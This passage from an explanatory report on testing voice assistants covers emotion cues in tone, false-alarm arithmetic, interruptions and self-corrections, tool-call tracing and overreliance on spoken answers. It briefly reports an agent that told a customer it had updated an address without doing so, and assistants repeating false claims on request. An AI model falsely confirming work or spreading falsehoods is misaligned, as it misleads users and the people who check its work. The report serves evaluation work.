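This research is about faces, and voices may carry more or less information. Luo and colleagues asked ten people to judge short excerpts of the synthetic voices the team had made. The listeners labeled 56% of the frustrated excerpts and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated. They were right 65.3% of the time overall, so they could hear mild frustration, but they also often heard it when it wasn't there.

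### When the tone contradicts the words

People sometimes say "I'm fine" while crying. Several recent benchmarks include cases like this, in which the speaker's voice contradicts their words.

In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested emotion recognition on recordings of sarcastic speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the speaker's emotion correctly in 36.9% of these clips, slightly less than the 39.0% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. It did use the voice to some extent. On neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken with different emotions, it scored 34.9%, about twice the 16.9% that always giving the most common answer would have scored.

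Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, made 378 synthetic clips in Chinese and English in which the speaker's tone conflicts with the words. In one, a soldier tells his parents he loves them in a terrified voice. Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, identified 75% of emotions in a standard set of acted speech but only 35% in these clips. Peng and colleagues built a system that processes sound and meaning separately, and it identified 59%. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), which tested the same sentences in seven speaking styles, also found that models relied more on words than on tone. One model judged "Go to hell!" angry in every style, even when the speaker was laughing.

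These tests all require the system to give a label. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) instead measured what commercial systems do. They tested OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni models in three roles, with five runs each. In every case, the speaker's words supported a routine outcome, and only the voice gave a reason to do something else.

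| The system's role | The caller | Outcome that ignores the voice | Runs with that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call | Cries and says everything is fine | Ends the call | 20 of 20 |
| Bank officer checking an $8,400 transfer | Approves it in a frightened voice | Releases the money | 19 of 20 |
| Charity recruiter | Agrees sarcastically to volunteer | Signs the caller up | 20 of 20 |

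Three of the four systems could usually detect the emotion in the caller's voice. When Bartelds and colleagues played the caller's opening words and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, these systems answered yes much more often for the emotional version than for the plain one. The experiment was small, with synthetic voices and one script per role, but the results were so uniform that a larger experiment would probably show the same pattern. A transcript of the dispatcher's call would look ordinary, so a reviewer who read only transcripts would miss the failure.

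High scores for emotionally fitting conversation don't rule out this failure either. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and GPT Realtime 2 ranked first and second for "emotion alignment" in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), yet both had hung up on the crying caller.

With video, a person's face and voice can also conflict, as when someone looks disappointed but keeps a composed tone. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (2025) found that models relied too heavily on the audio in such cases and neglected the face.

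Wang and Zhou (2026) point out in *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* that a mismatch between someone's words and their voice or face can also come from mixed feelings, a personal way of speaking, or the situation, so it does not prove that they are hiding something. For example, someone who says they're fine while crying may be crying with relief. Benchmarks that assign one true emotion to each clip leave these cases out.

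### Missing a cue and acting on a false one

An assistant can ignore a cue that matters or respond to one that isn't there. Testers need to count both kinds of error, because a change that reduces one can increase the other.

The largest test to do so is VoxParity, from *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026). It has 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, including healthcare, banking and emergency services. Each scenario keeps the words the same but changes the sound, and in nearly all of them the correct action changes too. For example, a customer agrees to have the electricity cut off on Friday, and in one version a medical monitor is beeping in the background.

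| | Carried out the routine request when the sound called for protection | Took protective action when nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 28 AI systems that take in audio | 41% | 12% |
| A cascade that reads only a transcript | 58% | 15% |
| About 20 human volunteers | 18% | 21% |

Each of the 28 systems missed real cues more often than it reacted to cues that weren't there. The volunteers' errors were more balanced, but the comparison is rough because Mangla told the volunteers that the caller's voice mattered but did not show them the written rules that all the systems received in many of the scenarios.

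A system can miss a cue, or notice it and still make the wrong decision, and these failures need different fixes. When a breathless caller asked for an inhaler refill, none of the four leading systems noticed the breathlessness, so better hearing might have helped. All four identified the medical monitor, but three still scheduled the disconnection. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise these systems' scores by 4 points out of 100, while perfect decisions about what they already hear would raise them by 28.

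Assistants are more likely to overlook quiet distress than panic. The four leading systems went along with the speaker's words in 6% of the cases where they had recognised acute alarm, such as gasping or panic, but in 52% of the cases where they had recognised a quieter state, such as confusion or resignation. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in detecting emotion. Seven of the eight models they tested detected acted anger in 73 to 100% of clips, but none labelled more than 3.1% of the mildly frustrated clips as frustrated when the words were neutral. A test that uses only acted rage will therefore greatly overstate how well an assistant detects emotion.

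Models also report emotional cues that are not there. One of the Qwen models in the study by Bartelds and colleagues called the calm bank customer frightened in all 20 trials. Models that describe what they see make similar errors. *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) tested 19 models that take in several kinds of input and found that they commonly made claims about emotion that the recording did not support. Neither larger models nor extra kinds of input reliably solved this.

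The bank test shows why testers should count both errors. When Bartelds and colleagues told GPT Realtime 2 to pay close attention to how the customer sounded, it referred the frightened customer to other staff in three of five runs, up from one. It also referred the calm customer in three of five runs, so a tester who looked only at the frightened calls would have recorded an improvement.

The systems did better with a more specific instruction not to approve the transfer on the words alone if the tone suggested pressure. GPT Realtime 2 then stopped four of five transfers when the caller sounded frightened and still approved four of five when the caller sounded calm. But a similar instruction barely helped the crying caller, whose call ended routinely in 19 of 20 runs.

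Results from Mangla also support writing the rule down. On emotional calls, Google's gemini-3.7-flash acted correctly 40% of the time with no stated rule, and 83% of the time with a rule and a written description of the caller's voice. The description came from the instructions used to make the clip. A real product would have to produce its own description, so it would probably gain less.

### Slurred speech, age and identity

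There is little direct evidence on whether assistants can detect intoxication. In the closest VoxParity case, an elderly person on a welfare call says "I'm alright, dear" in a slurred voice. All four leading systems identified the slurring, but they all logged a routine check-in when the stated policy called for a welfare check.

Slurred speech can come from alcohol, medication, exhaustion, a stroke or dysarthria, a group of speech disorders that recognisers handle badly, and the slurring alone doesn't show which. An assistant that assumes the person is drunk could delay help for a stroke or insult someone who always speaks that way. An assistant can respond to the possible danger without guessing the cause.

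Guesses about age also tend to follow the words more than the voice. Bartelds and colleagues had four older-sounding synthetic voices read lines a small child might say, about preschool and toy trucks, and told the systems to judge by the voice. GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in all 40 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gave an adult's age in 19 of 40. Human listeners' median age estimates ranged from 40 to 85.

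A child who talks like an adult might also pass for one, which is the more worrying mistake for a service that protects children. In VoxParity, when a child's voice asks to place a bet, the correct response is to suspend the bet and verify the customer's age. This treats the voice as a reason to check, and current evidence supports little more than that.

In the accent test, five voices with different accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. GPT Realtime 2 named the right accent in at most one of 15 runs per speaker. It usually named the country in the passage instead, and supported its answers with pronunciation details that were not in the recordings. A model's convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that it heard what it describes.

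Naming a speaker is a privacy risk, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to do it. An assistant can still usefully notice that a second person has joined the call, such as someone coaching an elderly customer through a bank transfer. Models seem to act on this kind of fact more readily than on a mood. When Mangla put a one-word label for the cue in the prompt, gemini-3.7-flash acted correctly on 97% of calls with a second voice but on only 59% of emotional or sarcastic calls.

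### An assistant built to respond to mood

Sympatheia is an assistant designed to adapt to the user's mood. It is an open speech model trained further on about 18,000 synthetic exchanges covering 12 moods. It can infer a mood from speech or receive one from another source, such as a camera, a heart or skin sensor, or the user's own description.

An AI judge scored replies from Sympatheia and Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, for empathy on a scale of 1 to 5. The two scored almost the same, 4.74 and 4.69, when they had to detect the emotion from the user's voice. When the voice was neutral and the systems received the mood separately, Sympatheia scored much higher, 4.37 against 2.59. Twenty people who rated replies in this second setting also preferred Sympatheia, by 3.86 to 3.32. Sympatheia's advantage therefore comes mostly from using mood information it is given.

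A camera can supply the estimate of the person's mood. Ten volunteers acted out emotions in front of a webcam while asking neutral questions, and replies scored 3.39 with the camera's estimate and 1.98 without it. Acted faces are an easy case, because people seldom show the expected expressions during real emotional episodes. In a separate test, adding small random errors to the mood's coordinates lowered the score from 4.32 to 3.79, and large errors lowered it to 3.30.

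The scoring favours an assistant that comments on feelings. The AI judge gave top marks for addressing the person's mood unless it was neutral, and human raters were instructed not to give high marks to replies that were merely kind or helpful. Some upset people would rather just have their question answered. The headline scores also don't show how often the assistant consoled someone who was fine.

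Dindar and colleagues warn that users might trust the assistant too much, that a wrong estimate might set off an exaggerated emotional response, and that someone could use the technology to make conversations more persuasive or manipulative. Voices, faces and body signals are sensitive data, and estimates may vary with culture, disability and personal style. They recommend that users opt in, know what the system collects and be able to switch the feature off. They also say that nobody should use the system for covert surveillance, and that using it for diagnosis or decisions about eligibility would need separate validation.

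### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a distress detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it catches 90% of real cases, and 95% specificity, meaning it raises no alarm in 95% of conversations without distress. A company runs it on 100,000 conversations, 200 of which involve real distress.

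| | Real distress | No distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 4,990 | 5,170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 94,810 | 94,830 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

share of alarms that are right = 180 / 5,170 ≈ 3.5%

At the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 99.8% for half the alarms to be right. The share of correct alarms also depends on how common distress is where the detector is used. On a crisis line where one caller in five was in real distress, the detector's alarms would be right about 82% of the time even without that improvement.

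Many tests give little indication of how many alarms would be right in everyday use. Luo and colleagues and Bartelds and colleagues, for example, both used equal numbers of emotional and neutral clips, which is a sensible way to compare models but not to estimate that number. A team needs to estimate how common distress is among its own users and recalculate how many alarms would be right. It should also check how often the detector runs. If the detector made a new judgement on each of ten turns, and its errors were independent, about 40% of calm conversations would set off at least one alarm.

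### Ask before presuming

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the assistant responds, so the assistant should ask the person before acting on what it infers. In the example, sending an ambulance for every alarm would mean 4,990 unnecessary trips. If the assistant asked a short question instead, 4,990 people would hear one they didn't need, but 180 people in distress would get a chance to say so.

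The question should allow for the possibility that the assistant is wrong. If a woman with a heavy cold sounds depressed, the assistant should ask "How are you doing with all this?" so that she can say she has a cold, rather than tell her what she feels by saying "You sound depressed." If she says she is fine and nothing else suggests danger, the assistant should accept that and carry on.

Asking the person doesn't always get a truthful answer. The crying caller had already said that everything was fine, and a frightened bank customer may be unable to speak freely because someone is standing over them. In such cases the assistant needs a cautious step that does little harm if the guess is wrong, such as holding the transfer for an hour or passing the call to a person. The developer has to choose that step in advance and write it into the assistant's instructions. Later safety tests should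 measure how well models respond once someone has made their distress clear.

Testers can check all this with pairs of recordings that have the same words and differ only in the voice. They should ask listeners outside the team whether they can hear the difference, then ask the assistant what it hears, then watch what it does in a full conversation. They should report missed cues and false alarms separately, and include recordings of people whose ordinary voices are flat, shaky or slurred.

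### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include a person's voice or face but not typed words. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed some parts of the Act but did not roll back anything that already applied, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

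Other uses are legal, with conditions. A call centre may use a voice system to track whether its customers sound irritable, but not whether its staff do. Since 2 August 2026 it has had to inform those customers, and the amendments did not postpone this duty, according to the National Law Review.

The Act also lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, which brings duties such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. The amendments moved the start of those duties to 2 December 2027, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

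It is less clear how the rules apply to a general assistant that only softens its voice when a user sounds tense. Paul, Weiss describes draft guidance that would require the provider of a multi-purpose system either to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its documentation, marketing and contracts or to take on the high-risk duties. A company that advertises its assistant's ability to sense how users feel would find it hard to exclude those uses consistently.

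## Testing pauses, interruptions and corrections

An assistant can get every word right and still fail because it speaks at the wrong moment or acts on a request the user has just changed. It has to decide whether a pause ends the user's turn, whether a sound such as "mhm" is an interruption, and how much of its current task to keep when the user changes part of it. It can err in either direction on each decision. With a pause, for example, it can cut the user off or keep waiting after they have finished.

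| What the user does | One error | The opposite error |
|---|---|---|
| A woman reporting a break-in stops to catch her breath | The assistant talks over her, and she never says that the man is still in the house | It keeps waiting after she has finished, and she thinks the line is dead |
| A patient makes a sound while the assistant explains a new medicine | It stops at "mhm", and he misses the warning at the end | It treats "wait, I'm allergic to that" as another "mhm" and carries on |
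| A traveller changes Rome to Milan | It books Rome | It switches to Milan but forgets that she needs a wheelchair |

### How an assistant decides that a turn has ended

Older voice systems use a turn detector, a small program that decides when the user has finished speaking. The simplest kind measures silence, as Advanced Voice Mode did. A "semantic" detector also uses the words, so it can wait after an unfinished phrase such as "my card number is four four one". With either kind, the much larger language model can't start until the detector has decided (Uberti and Malkani, 2026, *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*).

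Small error rates add up over a call. Suppose a detector judges 95% of mid-sentence pauses correctly, and a caller describing a car accident pauses 20 times. If the errors are independent:

chance of at least one cut-off = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

People who are upset, who stutter or who are speaking a second language tend to pause more, so this detector would cut them off more often than other callers.

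GPT-Live has no turn detector between the user and the voice model, so the model controls when it speaks. But other parts of ChatGPT, including the on-screen conversation and some safety systems, still need the conversation divided into turns. A server therefore works out whose turn it was as the speech comes in. The text, timing and speaker of the newest message can still change.

The server also keeps the assistant's replies coherent on screen when the user speaks during them, so someone who reads only the transcript may not notice that the assistant talked over the user. Testers should record the two voices on separate channels and count the overlaps in the recording.

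### Telling an interruption from "mhm"

*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) divides speech that overlaps with the assistant's into four cases: the user interrupts with a new request, gives a backchannel such as "uh-huh", turns to talk to someone else, or has other people talking in the background. The assistant should stop in the first case and keep talking in the other three. A system that stops whenever it detects a voice will handle every interruption but will also stop in the three cases where it should continue.

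*MTR-DuplexBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested this in synthetic ten-round conversations. It compared two open full-duplex models, Moshi and Freeze-Omni, with the half-duplex model VocalNet and a cascade built on GPT-4o. The table gives average success rates over the ten rounds.

| | Interruption | Pause | Background speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 54% | 85% | 26% |
| Freeze-Omni | 57% | 68% | 1% |
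| VocalNet | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cascade | 96% | 100% | 0% |

The results in the last two rows partly reflect how the test was set up. Zhang and colleagues assumed that VocalNet and the cascade would stop talking as soon as they detected speech, which guarantees failure with background voices. The perfect scores for pauses are also too high, since real half-duplex products do interrupt users who pause.

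The averages also hide how far the full-duplex models declined. Moshi handled background speech 53% of the time in the first round. It averaged 35.3% over the first five rounds and 25.7% over all ten, so its average for the last five was:

2 × 25.7% − 35.3% = 16.1%

A test with a single exchange would have reported 53%.

Zhang and colleagues also made harmful requests in every round, with and without interruptions. All four systems refused about 90% or more of these requests, and interruptions made no clear difference. That is mildly reassuring, but the requests came from a standard written set and the models are now old.

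### Corrections before the request is finished

People often correct themselves halfway through a request. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how assistants handle this by using a speech model, called the examiner, to play the user. In one task, the examiner orders a cold coffee and then asks for a hot one. It moves to the next stage only when the assistant has met the current stage's goal. A fast version of the examiner interrupts and gives backchannels (short responses such as "uh-huh"), while a slow version waits for the assistant to finish or fall silent. A Gemini model then scores how well the assistant handled the correction, from 1 to 5.

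| | Fast examiner | Slow examiner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| Moshi | 2.88 | 3.46 |
| Freeze-Omni | 2.74 | 3.50 |

The slower pace helped the two weaker systems but not GPT-Realtime, an OpenAI speech model for developers. All three got worse as conversations went on. The examiner was also GPT-Realtime, which may have given that system an advantage. The Gemini scores for corrections correlated with human ratings at 0.59, which is high enough to trust the large gaps in the table but not the difference between 4.02 and 3.94.

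These scores don't measure whether the assistant would have ordered the right coffee. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked what systems did with 100 recorded requests from 12 people, who spoke mostly into built-in microphones. The recordings include natural pauses, "ums" and false starts.

Each system had to call software functions, for instance to search for flights or cancel an order. It passed only if it called exactly the right functions with the right details.

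| | All requests passed | Requests with a self-correction passed | Spoke before the user finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 59% | 14% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35% | 19% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47% | 14% |
| Cascade | 45% | 18% | 33% |
| Grok | 43% | 29% | 26% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 35% | 48% |

The self-correction scores are all consistent with a test of 17 recordings, of which GPT-Realtime would have passed 10 and the cascade 3. The gap between these two systems is fairly convincing, but a larger test could easily change the order of the systems between them.

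One speaker asked for a flight to Rome on 1 June, then changed it to Milan on 3 June before finishing the request. Only GPT-Realtime got everything right. Gemini Live 3.1 called the search function 2.3 seconds before the speaker stopped, so it searched for Rome. The cascade also used Rome, because its speech recogniser had finalised the first version before the correction arrived. Ultravox searched for Milan but talked over the speaker with an unrelated remark about a passport number.

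Starting early saves time. On a request with three steps and no corrections, Gemini Live 3.1 finished in 3.9 seconds and GPT-Realtime in 9.2. A sensible compromise is to let the assistant start searches early, because it can discard them if the user corrects the request, but make it wait before it buys, cancels or sends anything.

*A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a way to wait without falling silent. The voice model says something like "Let me pull that up" and keeps listening before a second model acts, so the function call usually reflects the complete request. In tests on the same recordings, the best-matched version of this system did about as well as the smaller version of GPT-Realtime, and GPT-Realtime itself did better on almost every measure. The delay evidently doesn't make up for the system's other weaknesses.

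Some systems also act without telling the user. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply to 22 of the 100 requests, but in 86% of those cases it had called functions. A user who hears nothing will probably ask again, and may end up with two bookings.

### Changes while the assistant is answering

Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *EchoChain*, tested what happens when a user adds something important while the assistant is speaking. They started each interruption at a fixed delay after the assistant began its answer, so that every model faced the same timing. They found three common kinds of failure:

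- **Contextual inertia:** the assistant acknowledges the change but doesn't apply it. A user says she has to avoid caffeine, and it recommends a drink that contains caffeine.
- **Interruption amnesia:** the assistant forgets an earlier instruction. It gives times in two time zones, as the user asked, but stops doing so after another interruption.
- **Objective displacement:** the assistant answers the interruption and abandons the original request. A user who wants a comparison of regulations asks it to flag one more thing, and never gets the comparison.

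Modi and colleagues tested four models on 200 interrupted conversations. To pass a conversation, a model had to meet every criterion a human reviewer had written for it. Grok Voice Agent passed 48.5%, GPT-Realtime 45%, Amazon's Nova Sonic 2 26.5% and Gemini Live 2.5 16.5%. Gemini Live 2.5 met 64.8% of the individual criteria, so many of its failed answers were partly right.

The scores are also low because Modi and colleagues included only conversations that at least one model had appeared to fail. The results are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often an ordinary interruption causes an error.

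To find out how much of the trouble came from the interruptions, Modi and colleagues took 48 of the conversations and gave the models the same new information after they had finished speaking. Total failures across the four models fell from 92 to 55, or by 40.2%. If 60 of 100 interrupted runs fail, the number that would fail without the interruption is therefore about:

60 × (1 − 0.402) ≈ 36

About 24 of the 60 failures go away when the user waits, so a team that fixed only its handling of interruptions would still have about 36.

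The true effect of interrupting may be smaller than 40.2%. The set included only conversations where a model had failed the interrupted version. Models vary from run to run, so some of these failures would probably have been passes on a second attempt. Running the interrupted version twice would show how much of the drop was due to chance.

### Complete customer-service calls

The τ-Voice benchmark, cited earlier for its evidence on accents, combines these problems in complete calls. Ray and colleagues gave voice agents 278 tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, and checked the company's database at the end. They say the results are directly comparable with those from an existing text benchmark because the tasks, tools and scoring match.

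GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks by text. The three voice agents completed 31 to 51% when the simulated callers had American accents, no background noise and no interruptions. With noise, varied accents and interruptions, they completed 26 to 38%. The share of text performance they retained was therefore:

26 / 85 ≈ 31% for the worst agent, and 38 / 85 ≈ 45% for the best

Most of the loss occurred even without interruptions. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason step by step before answering, completed 54% of tasks, only slightly more than the best voice agent in clean conditions. This suggests that much of the gap comes from voice agents having too little time to reason before answering.

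Ray and colleagues also measured the effect of turn-taking alone on the shop tasks by adding interruptions, backchannels, coughs and asides to clean calls. The share of tasks completed fell from 71% to 57% for OpenAI's agent and from 45% to 33% for Google's. It rose from 48% to 52% for xAI's, which may be chance variation.

| | Responded or stopped talking when it should | Spoke before the caller finished | Ignored sounds it should ignore |
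|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| xAI | 83% | 84% | 57% |
| Google | 69% | 21% | 54% |

OpenAI's agent looks by far the best until the last column, where it does badly because it reacted to almost every "mm-hmm", cough and remark to someone else. In one call, a customer said "Give me a moment" to another person, and Google's agent broke off its question to reply "Sure, take your time." Earlier in the call, the customer had interrupted to choose which problem to deal with first. The agent stopped talking, as it should, but then said nothing for five seconds. Such a silence is only annoying when someone is exchanging a jigsaw puzzle, but a frightened caller might hang up.

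No single score can measure how well an assistant handles pauses, interruptions and corrections, so a team has to decide which errors would harm its own users most. A crisis line should probably accept longer silences so that it cuts callers off less often. A service that reads out safety instructions needs to keep talking when the user says "mhm" but stop at once when they say "wait".

*Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests what happens when a user adds, reprioritises or withdraws a request while the assistant's tools are running. It also tests interruptions while the assistant is reading out a result. These tests matter most for assistants whose voice model delegates tasks to a slower model, because the slower model may still be making a booking that the user has just told the voice model to cancel.

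### Following an action from speech to the final record

One agent in the τ-Voice tests told a customer "I've updated your shipping address" without changing anything. The error isn't apparent from a recording or transcript, so testers can catch it only by checking the address on file.

OpenAI's guide to evaluating GPT-Live agents shows how to make such a check. In its main example, a caller asks for a table for two at 7 p.m. in the name of Maya, on "August 7—sorry, August 6". A tester can follow that request through these stages:

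1. **Audio:** the complete recording reached the model.
2. **Understanding:** the transcript includes the correction.
3. **Delegation:** the voice model passed on a request for 6 August.
4. **Function call:** the second model called the booking function once, with the right name, date, time and number of people.
5. **Application state:** the restaurant's system contains one new booking, on 6 August, and none on the 7th.
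6. **Confirmation:** the assistant told the caller the right date, and only after the booking had succeeded.

The first stage that failed shows what to fix. If the transcript is right but the function call has the wrong date, for example, better speech recognition won't help. If the booking is right but the caller was never told, the fault is in how the result got back to the voice model.

OpenAI's guide recommends starting with single requests in a synthetic voice, then replaying human recordings with noise, a poor phone line or an echo. The assistant may mistake an echo for a second request and book twice. Neither step can test whether the assistant stops for an interruption or ignores a backchannel, so the last step is a continuous conversation with a simulated caller. The guide's simulated caller also runs on GPT-Live, so it may share the assistant's timing and be easier for it to talk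 to than a person.

The test set should also include requests that must leave the record unchanged. For example, asking whether a table is free should not create a booking. If a caller keeps asking to cancel someone else's reservation, the assistant should refuse each time and leave the reservation in place.

A sample run published by OpenAI shows why testers shouldn't rely on the headline result. The run passed because the final booking was correct, even though the assistant had made only one of two expected function calls. If the missing call had been an identity check, a team would want the run to fail, and the guide lets developers mark such steps as critical. The assistant missed no replies, but the run got a response rate of 75% because the scoring program counted the caller's goodbye as two chances to reply. Testers should listen to a sample of recordings before they trust a score.

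### Does full-duplex speech solve the problem?

OpenAI argues that many of these errors come from older designs, which full-duplex models replace. It reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1, an older model. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems.

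The argument is plausible, and the gains are large enough that some of them are probably real. Meyer and colleagues also provide some outside support, since GPT-Live-1 was one of the two best systems in their test with a television playing behind the caller. But OpenAI chose the comparisons, which are mostly with its own older models. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports, for instance, that Advanced Voice Mode did worst on OpenAI's internal telecoms test. OpenAI also says that GPT-Live-1 ranks first on Tau3, a set of customer-service tasks, but it was paired with GPT-6 Astra, which presumably accounts for much of the result.

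None of the independent tests described here included GPT-Live, so they don't show whether it avoids the failures found in other systems. According to Ray and colleagues, the commercial systems they tested rely on voice activity detection (detecting when someone is speaking) to manage turns. Those systems' failures support OpenAI's criticism of older systems.

Being able to listen while speaking is not enough to handle corrections well. Moshi and Freeze-Omni can both do this, but they handled corrections worse than GPT-Realtime. Many of the EchoChain failures also persisted when nobody interrupted, which suggests problems with memory and reasoning. If the voice model has already delegated a task to a second model, it may recognize "make that Milan" correctly while the second model still buys a ticket to Rome.

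Neither OpenAI nor Google seems to have published interruption scores for its newest model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1.1 recognises letters and digits more reliably and follows instructions better, but gives no results for interruptions. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* describes Gemini 3.8 Live as a major advance on 3.1, the version that failed the Milan request, but Gemini 4 Live is newer than both. A team choosing between GPT-Live-1.1 and Gemini 4 Live will have to run its own tests. It could start with a destination that changes mid-sentence, a remark meant for someone else in the room, and a booking that the caller cancels while the assistant is still making it.

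## Testing whether spoken answers are true and rightly trusted

An assistant can hear a question correctly, answer at the right moment and still say something false. The harm depends on whether the listener believes it, so testers need to measure both how often answers are wrong and how often people act on the wrong ones.

People accept many wrong answers even in text, which they can reread. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and in 9 of those the participant's final answer matched it. Average confidence was slightly higher in those nine cases (6.15) than in the four where the participant disagreed with ChatGPT (5.61). Across 47 cases, participants corrected a wrong answer only three times between the first and second parts of the study, and in two of those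 ChatGPT had corrected itself first. People often seem to rely on the assistant to catch its own errors, though these numbers are small.

### Does speech make overreliance worse?

There are good reasons to expect that it does, but little direct evidence about current assistants.

One reason is that a listener can't look back over the words as a reader can, and has to remember them or ask for a repeat. Suppose an assistant says "take two tablets now, then one every six hours, but no more than four a day". A listener who forgets the limit but follows the rest will take five tablets in the first 24 hours. This explanation is plausible, but it still needs a direct test that gives people the same words in speech and in text. The nearest evidence comes from text. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that longer answers can make people rely too heavily on an AI model's explanation of whether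 an answer is correct. Long spoken answers may have a similar effect.

A spoken answer can also leave out the sources and caveats in the written result it is based on. When GPT-Live delegates a question, citations reach the developer's application as separate data, so the user won't see them unless the application displays them. OpenAI also trains the voice model to paraphrase the results aloud, which can turn "usually safe, but check with a pharmacist if you take blood thinners" into "that's usually safe". OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompting GPT-Live*, gives two sample instructions for changing the assistant's tone, and both tell it to keep every fact and qualification. A team can test whether the assistant does so by counting how many of the numbers, conditions and warnings in the written result also appear in the spoken answer.

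The third worry is that people mistake fluent delivery for knowledge. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) tested part of this by giving people forecasts based on uncertain data, some mainly in speech and others mainly in text. People were a little more confident in their decisions with speech, averaging 85.5 against 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100. There was no detectable difference in their trust in the forecasts, and a faster voice did not make them more confident. An earlier study did find that format affected trust, and the 2024 study may have missed this effect because it presented each forecast in two formats at once.

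These results only weakly support the idea that speech causes overreliance. They come from forecasts rather than false answers from an assistant, and extra confidence is harmful only if the quality of the decision doesn't justify it. Speaking rate is also just one part of sounding sure, so a test comparing confident and hesitant voices would need to vary pauses, pitch and emphasis too.

*Building Trust Through Voice* (2024) described the effect of vocal tone on trust in voice assistants as "largely unexplored". The assistants it discussed offered few voices. Amazon's Alexa, for example, had one male and one female voice per accent. Developers using GPT-Live can now set the tone with a sentence, and one of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a fast radio announcer who sounds "confident and lively". Developers would do well to test whether people believe false answers more often when they hear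 them in that voice before using it for medical or financial questions.

Some evidence suggests that people notice when an assistant is unreliable. *Detecting Distrust Towards the Skills of a Virtual Assistant Using Speech* (2020) recorded people talking to an older kind of assistant that was reliable in one condition and unreliable in the other. Given two sets of recordings from the same person, a program could tell which came from which condition up to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The speech features that helped it do so resembled those of speech to infants, non-native speakers and people with hearing loss. So people seem to change how they talk to an assistant that keeps making mistakes. But an assistant that is right 19 times out of 20 gives them much less reason to be wary, and they may well accept the one wrong answer.

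### How accurate is the voice model on its own?

The Gemini 3.1 Flash Live result described earlier is the clearest evidence that a voice model loses accuracy when it answers immediately, because it compares the same model at two thinking settings.

Delegation is meant to restore that lost accuracy. GPT-Live-1 scored much higher than Advanced Voice Mode on graduate-level science questions, but the two systems also have different voice models, so the gap doesn't show how much delegation contributed. According to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, GPT-Live-1 was also on its high reasoning setting, which most spoken questions may not use.

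OpenAI ran the safety evaluations in the July system card with delegation on, to match how people use the product. This is the right way to judge the whole system, but it reveals little about the answers the voice model gives by itself. A team can test those by putting the same questions to the voice model with delegation off, the voice model with delegation on, and the background model in text. The difference between the first two scores is what delegation adds, and the difference between the last two is what the system loses by failing to delegate, passing on too little context, or garbling the result.

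How often the voice model delegates matters a great deal:

accuracy = share delegated × accuracy of the background model + share answered alone × accuracy of the voice model

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the background model gets 90% of a set of hard questions right and the voice model gets 50%. If the voice model delegates 70% of them, and which ones it delegates has nothing to do with their difficulty:

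0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%

The user hears every answer in the same voice and may not be able to tell which model produced it. Developers can fix part of this problem through the list of the background model's capabilities, which GPT-Live uses to decide what to hand over. If a pharmacy's list mentions refills but leaves out drug interactions, the voice model may answer a question about interactions itself. OpenAI recommends testing requests that need background work, requests the voice model can handle, and corrections to work already under way.

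Testers should also vary how they ask a question. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 20 false claims on three voice assistants, using a neutral question, a leading question and a malicious request for a radio piece. Winsome Marketing's *When You Ask Your AI Voice Bot to Lie, It Often Will* reports that with malicious requests, ChatGPT Voice repeated 50% of the claims, Gemini Live 45% and Alexa+ none. These percentages measure how readily someone could use an assistant to produce misinformation. The neutral and leading questions matter more for overreliance, since most users aren't trying to get a false answer. Twenty claims is also a small set, so an assistant that repeats none of them could still have a true failure rate of about 15%.

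### Reporting a result before it exists

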